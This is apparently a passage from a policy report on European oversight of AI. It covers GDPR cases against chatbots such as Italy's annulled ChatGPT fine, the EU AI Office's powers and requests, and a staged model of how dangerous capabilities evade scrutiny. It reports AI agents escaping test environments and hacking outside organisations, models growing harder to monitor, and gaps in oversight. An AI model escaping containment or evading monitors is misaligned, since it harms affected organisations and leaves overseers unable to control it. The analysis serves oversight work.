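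Complaints are also rising quickly. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reports that 2025 was a record year for many authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints that year, almost five times as many as in 2024. It linked the rise to AI tools and rejected most of the complaints as inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Authorities still have to read complaints before rejecting them, so they may have less time for their own inquiries, including those into chatbots, if chatbots make complaints easier to write.

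### The one-stop shop

The GDPR's one-stop shop gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Without it, a company with users all over Europe could face a separate case in every country. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. The other authorities concerned can object, and if the authorities can't agree, the EDPB issues a binding decision. An authority other than the lead can still handle a purely local case, take urgent temporary measures, or act if the lead authority declines to.

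A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can pursue it. Many large US companies have their EU establishment in Dublin. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* lists Meta, Google, Apple and LinkedIn among the companies that answer mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission for this reason.

Authorities opened 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025 and reached 572 final decisions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. For the second year in a row, the EDPB had no disputes to settle. The Board takes this as a sign that authorities increasingly agree, but it could also mean that some have stopped objecting to decisions they dislike.

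### Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of this from the press. On 30 March its president signed an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there.

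The order went well beyond the bug. As the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts, the authority suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, produced false statements about people and had no way of keeping out children under 13. On 11 April it offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, which came down to five demands:

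- explain publicly how it trained its models on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
- let people object to this use, and have false information about them corrected or deleted
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely either on consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its purpose outweighs the effect on people
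- ask users their age at once, and introduce proper age checks by the end of September
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the authority.

On 28 April, OpenAI reported that it had made the changes the authority wanted by the end of that month, and ChatGPT became available again. The company had published a new privacy policy, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis and added forms for opting out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could easily enter a false one. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements and invited people to send it their requests. In September it told the authority that it would use an outside company, Yoti, to check ages. One of Yoti's methods estimates a person's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

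For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertising space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The authority objected strongly. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, which the authority also thought unlikely to reach enough people.

The investigation went on for another year and a half. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The regulator found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had given people too little information, had not checked users' ages and had not carried out the earlier campaign.

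### The Court of Rome annuls the fine

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome ruled on only the first, that Italy had no jurisdiction, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), turns on a few dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no establishment in the EU |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms an Irish subsidiary |
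| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally notifies OpenAI of the alleged violations |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante imposes the fine |

The Garante argued that the one-stop shop covered only violations still under way when Ireland took the lead. It had sent those to the Irish authority and kept the ones it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for that distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that when a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, "any" pending proceedings move to the new lead authority. Only a final decision fixes jurisdiction, and the Garante issued its decision nearly nine months after Ireland was recognised as lead authority.

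The Garante noted that, according to the same opinion, the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations. The court replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". It added that whether a violation has ended is part of the merits, and that a court should know who has jurisdiction before it looks at the merits. Authorities in other countries had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, but the judge considered the question new enough to make each side pay its own costs.

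Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unpersuasive. They think that who can act should depend on whether the violation is over. They also doubt that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, since a lead authority's jurisdiction comes from the establishment. If they are right, the ruling took the case from Italy and left no authority able to pursue it. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that has no EU establishment and is being investigated separately by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case could collapse.

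In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the merits. The EDPB's 2019 opinion supports that view, since under it the case continues with the new lead authority. But the opinion is not binding, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The EDPB has also not been entirely consistent. Its ChatGPT taskforce wrote in 2024 that proceedings about "continuing or continuous" violations should move to the lead authority, which seems closer to the Garante's position than the court's.

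The most useful evidence would be an Irish decision on how OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Until Ireland issues one, a company under investigation has some reason to open an EU office quickly, and ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country as a "strategic lever for risk management". OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the emergency order, so the dates don't show that it was trying to avoid the Garante's jurisdiction.

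The day after the ruling, the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons. No appeal seems to have become public by early December 2026, although the Garante could have filed one without announcing it.

### The AI fines that remain

The Garante has fined at least two chatbot companies besides the one in the annulled decision, and one of those fines came after the court's ruling. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), "One Fine, Zero Survivors", is therefore wrong as a description of all AI fines. The article itself makes the narrower claim that the annulled decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public.

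| Service | Fine | Main faults | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | €15 million, November 2024 | Legal basis, information, age checks, unreported breach | Annulled March 2026 |
| Replika (Luka) | €5 million, April 2025 | Legal basis, information, age checks | Under challenge in court; no outcome public |
| Character.AI (Character Technologies) | €158,000, July 2026 | Information, late risk assessment, protection of children | No annulment public |

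The Garante restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, two months before the order against ChatGPT. When it announced the fine in *AI* (2025), it also opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trains the underlying model. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *AI*, this inquiry covers the legal basis for every stage of the model's life.

The authority opened the Character.AI case on its own initiative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Among other things, it faulted Character Technologies for appointing an EU representative late. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies with no establishment in the EU, so the company presumably had no establishment there and could not have used the one-stop shop. If so, the ruling in the OpenAI case would not threaten this fine.

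Regulators also issued earlier fines over non-generative AI. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database, had received more than €90 million in fines across the EU and Britain by mid-2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. These included €20 million from the Garante. A British tribunal had overturned the British fine, and the regulator was appealing.

An authority can sometimes avoid the one-stop shop by relying on a law other than the GDPR. The Garante fined Meta €805 million under Italy's Privacy Code, which requires consent before a company reads information stored on a phone. That rule comes from a separate EU directive that has no one-stop shop. This option is of little use in disputes over AI training, most of which are about the GDPR itself.

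### Early orders in Italy, engagement elsewhere

Italy has continued to act early. The Garante's *Press Room* shows that it asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025 and blocked the service two days later. In October 2025 it stopped Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photos of real people.

Ireland has relied more on talks with companies, with some success. In June 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. After discussions with the Irish authority, it paused the plan for nearly a year. When it went ahead in May 2025, it gave people clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. But the authority has also turned to the courts. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from training the Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed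 to stop permanently.

The French authority, the CNIL, received at least five complaints about ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 it had published no decision on ChatGPT's launch, but it had issued detailed recommendations on how to develop AI models lawfully. Britain has its own version of the GDPR and has been outside the one-stop shop since it left the EU. Its regulator also held talks with Meta. Although a 2025 law requires the regulator to promote innovation, it has promised to scrutinize unlawful training more closely.

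The authorities differ partly in emphasis, since Italy publishes guidance too. But they differ more than individual examiners do, because they disagree about how they should use their powers.

Temporary stops have worked faster than fines. Italy's emergency order led to changes in ChatGPT within a month. The fine came nineteen months after the order and lasted sixteen months. Cross-Border Data Forum also credits the Irish talks with real changes at Meta. In all of these cases, the authority could stop the company from using the data, or ask a court to. Engagement might achieve much less without that power.

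Fines are slow, and courts can annul them. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It largely upheld the findings against the company, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A cautious official could reasonably conclude that a quiet agreement is better than a fine that may be overturned. But an agreement sets no precedent. Other developers can't learn from the Meta talks what the law requires of them, and the public doesn't know what the Irish authority asked for and failed to get.

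### What Opinion 28/2024 left to each authority

During its talks with Meta, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The opinion gives national authorities shared tests for three questions, but they have to answer them case by case.

The GDPR applies to a trained model itself only if the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of getting someone's data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is "insignificant", a threshold the Board did not quantify.

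Two authorities could apply the opinion faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one tried more prompts. If a model reveals a real person's details once in every 10,000 prompts, an authority that tries 1,000 has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, while one that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find several examples.

A developer can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using personal data, as OpenAI did from April 2023, if it has a lawful and clearly stated purpose, needs the data to achieve it and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The last condition depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Authorities may well differ on whether someone who posted on a public forum in 2012 should have expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot.

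The third question is what happens to an unlawfully trained model. An authority can impose remedies ranging from a fine to deletion of the whole model. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, its later use may be lawful despite the earlier violation.

The EDPB had good reasons to leave room for judgment, since models differ and each national authority is independent by law. But under the one-stop shop, the Irish authority exercises much of that judgment. If it is patient with developers, its approach will mostly apply to people in Italy and France too.

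### What the authorities did not ask

In April 2023 the Garante asked OpenAI about the March breach, how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, and how it kept out young children. ChatGPT subscribers were already using GPT-4. OpenAI's report on that model, published the month before, discussed its potential to help with cyberattacks and dangerous chemicals, but the Garante did not ask about either.

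The GDPR protects people against the misuse of their personal data, so an authority that demanded the results of tests on whether a model could help make biological weapons would have struggled to show a legal basis for doing so. The law requires companies to keep personal data secure and to assess high risks to people before they process it. An authority could therefore ask whether an attacker could steal the conversations stored on a developer's servers, but it has no general mandate to ask whether the developer's model could help someone attack a bank.

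The Garante's mandate affected which facts came to light. OpenAI told the Garante where its training data came from, how it filtered out some websites with large amounts of personal data, and how it removed personal details when it refined its models. The Garante collected this information to find out whether OpenAI had a right to use the data. An examiner of dangerous capabilities would want some of the same information, because a model's training data can indicate what it might be able to do.

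If the developer of the unreleased model described earlier, which can break into corporate networks, had an establishment in Ireland and had trained the model on Europeans' data, the Irish authority might be able to investigate the developer. The authority could find out whose data the developer had used and on what legal basis, and could perhaps order it to delete the model, all without learning that the model was dangerous.

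A supervisor of frontier AI can copy the Garante's method more easily than its agenda. The Garante acted within days, listed what the company had to do, and let the product return once the company had done most of it. The jurisdiction problem should be smaller under the EU AI Act, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models centrally and a company would not change its supervisor by opening an office in Dublin.

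Complaints would be a much poorer guide to dangerous capabilities than to misuse of data. A security researcher in Poland complained after ChatGPT made up details of his life, and the privacy group noyb brought a complaint in Austria about the same kind of error. Both could point to a false answer. Someone whose bank might one day be attacked with an unreleased model has nothing to complain about yet and probably doesn't know the model exists.

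## How the EU AI Office supervises frontier developers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises frontier developers for the whole EU, so it does not need a one-stop shop. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and pursue fines. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information. Lawyers were also disputing whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models.

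### From private talks to a recall

| Tool | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Ask for explanations and improvements, without formal powers | In use since 2025; the contents are private |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | First round on 24 August, more questions in the autumn |
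| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint outside experts to do so | None |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | Request changes that reduce a systemic risk | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Take up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None; proceedings reportedly in preparation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit a model's availability in the EU or take it off the market | None; a spokesman has mentioned it in public |

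The Commission doesn't have to use these tools in order. For example, it could request a recall without fining anyone first. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

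A technical compliance dialogue is a private discussion in which the Office assesses a developer's practices and asks for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. This is partly because officials could do little except talk during the year before their enforcement powers began. The Commission planned to hold at least as many dialogues after August 2026 as before, and to use formal powers where talking was not enough.

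There are also practical reasons to use informal meetings. An official can follow up a puzzling answer on the spot, and a developer may explain an ambiguous test result more openly if it isn't creating written evidence for a possible fine. But remarks in an informal meeting aren't covered by the Commission's power to fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. Outsiders also can't tell what the Office asked for or whether it got it.

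### The Code of Practice as a source of questions

Officials can take subjects for these talks from the Code of Practice, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta is the best-known developer that has not.

For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they keep to it, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, under Commission guidelines that Christoph describes. The Code is therefore voluntary in roughly the same way as bank guidance.

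The Code also makes the officials' job easier, because they can ask a signatory whether it did what it promised instead of arguing about what the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks in Article 55 requires.

Some of those promises are still very general. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study of how to interpret this promise, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study examines the commitment's wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for providers. It also includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which divides the responsibility into four parts.

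The questions below are illustrative and do not come from the Commission's checklist.

| Responsibility under Measure 8.1 | Meaning | A question an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company handles systemic risk | What did the board last change after hearing about a dangerous capability? |
| Risk ownership | Managing a particular risk | Who answers for the hacking ability of the newest in-house model? |
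| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and watching how the process works | When did these staff last disagree with a risk owner, and what happened? |
| Risk assurance | Giving an independent view of whether the process is adequate | Who receives the assurance team's report, and does the training team see it first? |

A developer must describe this division of responsibility in its safety and security framework, so an examiner can compare the document with what staff say in interviews. Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It may be the most useful of the three measures for an examiner, because computing power is easy to measure. For example, records should show whether the safety team waited six weeks for computing time to test a model already in use in-house.

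Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to check than a list of responsibilities. A company could name someone for every responsibility on the list and still ignore those people. Examiners would have to ask for cases in which one of them delayed or changed something.

### Access to models under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for testing a model. To evaluate a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants, the technical conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have.

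The provider must not impose technical limits that would "materially impede" the evaluation. If examiners want to know how well a released model can break into corporate networks, and the public version refuses to try, the provider would probably have to give them a version without that safeguard. The decision can also specify how fast the model must respond, which matters because a test that needs thousands of attempts is impractical on a slow connection.

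The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what examiners do with the model. A developer that read the examiners' prompts would learn which abilities worried them and could train the next version to do well on the same tests. But logs also help a company notice theft or misuse, and without them it would be harder to find out how weights had leaked during an evaluation or to show that an examiner was not responsible. The regulation allows the Commission to demand this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so officials could leave ordinary security logs running and block only the recording of examiners' prompts.

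Outside experts can carry out evaluations for the Commission. In judging an expert's independence, it has to consider:

- shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider
- contracts with that provider, or with any other, over at least the previous twelve months
- earlier evaluations that the expert did for the Commission.

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably necessary because many of the people who can test a frontier model have recently worked with one of its developers. Counting earlier evaluations should help keep a small group of experts from becoming too familiar with the companies, but it also makes the most experienced evaluators somewhat harder to reappoint. Experts have to declare their interests and keep what they learn secure, and providers can object to an expert they consider unsuitable.

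The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a *prima facie* breach of the AI Act, meaning one that the evidence shows at first sight. It could act nearly as fast as the US did with the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June, but it would have to connect its order to a law about AI. The regulation sets no expiry date for interim measures. A developer might argue in court that the Commission can't give itself this power in a regulation on procedure, because the AI Act's articles on supervising these models do not mention it.

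Fines take longer because the Commission first has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total normally can't exceed ten. For a failure in July 2026, the Commission would have until July 2036, extended by any time the courts spent on the case.

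### The requests of 24 August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggests. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

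Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not tell Euractiv which companies had received the safety questions, but she said some leading developers had not because the Office had been in close dialogue with them for months. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* also reports over 30 recipients, and Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55. Together, these accounts suggest that many companies received questions about the basic duties and far fewer received questions about safety.

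Virkkunen described the safety questions under three headings:

- **Security:** how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside
- **Monitoring of use:** how developers watch what people do with a model after its release.

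In October she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

The Commission has not published the requests, so outsiders can't be sure what they left out. But Virkkunen did not mention the results of dangerous capability tests, or models that a developer uses only in-house. The questions on monitoring, as she described them, concern models the public can already use. A developer could fully and honestly describe its security measures, outside evaluators and customer monitoring without revealing that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks. The Office may have asked about such models in its private dialogues, or learned of them from signatories' reports.

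Putting the same questions to several developers resembles a horizontal review. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) similarly forecast that the Office would begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. But leaving out the companies the Office already talks to makes comparison harder. The Office may know more about those companies, but it will have learned it through different meetings and questions.

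### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

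Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, according to press accounts that Constantin summarises. It isn't entirely clear how these requests relate to the ones in August. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen spoke about requests and named the same three subjects as before, but no companies.

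The later questions were more specific. Uuk reported in November that, according to a Commission spokesperson, they covered how many incidents had happened, which parts of the EU they affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about the number of incidents is a good one because it also covers cases that did not become public. But officials would still be relying on the companies' own counts, and a developer could truthfully leave out an escape it had failed to notice. To check the answer, the Office would need something like network logs from the test environments, and no public account mentions that it requested them.

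In the latest news, from 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both statements can be true, because officials can prepare a case before anyone decides to open it.

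Formal proceedings could lead to a fine, but opening them would not establish that either company had broken the law. The Commission can already demand documents and evaluate models without opening proceedings. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

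### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as quoted in Open Future's (2025) response to a Commission consultation.

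The summer's incidents happened during testing, and there is a dispute over whether the Act covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the dispute in October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sets out both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform with operations around the world, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

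The virus comparison explains why the EU should care, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the law. The exemption depends on whether a developer has released the model, not on where the damage occurs. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in "real world conditions" from the exemption, which might help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape isn't obviously one.

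The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. The duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risks covers risks from developing a model. A provider also has to tell the Commission when it knows that a model in development belongs to the most advanced category, so at least one duty starts before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in Europe and have signed the Code. The Commission could argue that it is judging how those companies manage risk, and that the escapes are evidence of how well they do it.

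People familiar with the case seem to have had something like this in mind when they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory is broader than the official's position in October, because it could cover a poorly run test even if nothing escaped. A developer would reply that its duties apply to each model separately, and that it has none for a model it has not released.

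Two facts could narrow the dispute. The first is whether an agent ran on a model that was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption for work before release would then not apply. In September the Commission would not discuss which model versions were available there. The second is timing, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The implementing regulation does not settle whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct before August.

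Companies also use unreleased models for internal work other than testing. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might be essential to that product, though nobody has tested this argument in court.

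Whether the Act covers unreleased models affects nearly every tool the Office has. If an unreleased model is not a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act, the Commission may have no right to demand its weights, and could not base an interim measure on a breach of duties that do not yet apply. It could still ask about the model in a dialogue, but the developer could decline to answer. This narrow reading seems stronger for a single model that has never left its test environment, while a wider reading seems stronger for a company's general security and risk management. An examiner could learn a good deal about unreleased models from those company-wide practices.

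### Staff and outside help

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If all 40 worked on five leading developers, each developer would get a team of eight, about half the size of the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest US banks in 2014. In practice, the unit also has to deal with smaller providers.

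Christoph cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the size of the safety unit, though other staff in the Office also work on these models. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its target is best read as an advocate's estimate. The public staffing figures do not include a budget for supervision, so it is hard to say how much testing the Office could pay for.

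The Office's workload has also grown since August, when it began enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules for two groups of AI systems: those whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division of work and lists the help available to the Office, including a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Employees can report possible violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, which may be the Office's best chance of hearing about an in-house model that its developer has not mentioned.

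The panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead the Office to evaluate a model. In October its members told Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. The panel does not seem to have publicly issued a formal alert since then.

The Office can also buy expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents. Contracting could provide skills faster than hiring, but the contractors would probably have to come from the same small pool of evaluators.

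In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found. Checking a written answer about security may take one official a few days, but repeating a difficult hacking test takes specialists, computing power and a realistic practice network. The Office has the legal power to repeat such a test on a released model but has not publicly used it.

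## Where dangerous capabilities could escape scrutiny

An AI agency could have every legal power it needs and still miss a dangerous model, because officials can pick the wrong developer, ask the wrong question or misread the answer. Any of the six stages from a risk to its correction can fail, and which one fails tends to depend on the risk. For example, examiners may be months late in testing a model that can attack computer networks, even though the test is fairly easy. When an AI agent strays outside its limits, it leaves a clear record that perhaps nobody reads.

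### A calculation with assumed numbers

Give each stage a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it succeeds if every earlier stage has succeeded. The chance that the developer corrects the risk is then the product of all six:

P(corrected) = P(covered) × P(selected) × P(asked) × P(recognised) × P(escalated) × P(fixed)

If the chances are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 1, their product is 0.054, so the developer would correct the risk 5.4% of the time. Nobody has measured these values for AI. They are assumptions that only illustrate how moderate failure rates compound.

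| Stage | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this stage never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the risk | 0.9 | 6% |
| Officials select the developer | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| An examiner asks the right question | 0.4 | 13.5% |
| The examiner recognises the problem | 0.6 | 9% |
| Officials escalate it | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| The developer corrects it | 1 | 5.4% |

Perfect legal coverage would raise the overall chance only from 5.4% to 6%, while doubling the chance that an examiner asks the right question, from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise it to 10.8%. The gain from perfect coverage is small only because the example starts with most of it in place. If the law gives officials no power over a risk, no examination follows, and the overall chance is zero however good the examiners are.

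A change at one stage can also affect the next. Examiners who ask harder questions will get more technical answers, which they may be worse at judging. If asking the right questions twice as often cut the chance of recognition from 0.6 to 0.45, the overall chance would rise to 8.1% instead of 10.8%.

Repeating the examination helps less than one might expect. Four independent attempts would give a chance of about 20%, but the attempts are not independent if the examiners use the same law and the same list of questions each time. If neither the law nor the list is changed to cover what it omits, no number of repeat examinations can raise the chance above 36% (0.9 × 0.4).

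### Waiting for the next examination

If examiners visit a developer once a year and it releases a model on a random date, the next visit comes six months later on average. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months.

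| Examinations | Average wait | Growth over the average wait | Growth over the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Every six months | 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

By the time examiners reach a model that has been waiting for examination, the newest models can do tasks about three times as long as it can, and the developer may already be using one of them in-house.

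METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a time horizon three times as long doesn't make a model three times as dangerous. The measurements are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for one recent model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If horizons doubled every seven months, the slower trend METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would grow by a factor of 1.8 during the six-month wait. An agency couldn't fill the gap with METR's results, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models late and skips others for lack of capacity.

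Models that never reach the public are even easier to miss. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house for three months and then replaces it. A yearly visit has a 25% chance of beginning while the model is in use. Examiners who arrive later could ask for its records, if they know it existed and the company kept them.

### How four risks might fare at each stage

The entries below are judgements from the evidence in this and earlier sections. Bold marks the stage that looks weakest for each risk.

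| Stage | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Faster AI research | Agents outside their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for large harms | Good for large harms | **Mostly indirect** | Partial |
| Selection | **Often too late** | Likely | Unlikely without a release | Mostly after an incident |
| Question | Easy for released models | Fairly easy | No standard question | **Rarely covers unnoticed incidents** |
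| Recognition | Often clear from a test | **Needs specialists and large trials** | Ambiguous evidence | Clear once somebody finds the record |
| Escalation | Likely after a successful test attack | Hard if the harm looks improbable | Hard, with no harm to point to | Likely if outsiders suffered |
| Correction | May fail on the next version | May fail on the next version | Costly for the developer | Incomplete so far |

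### Cyberattack capability

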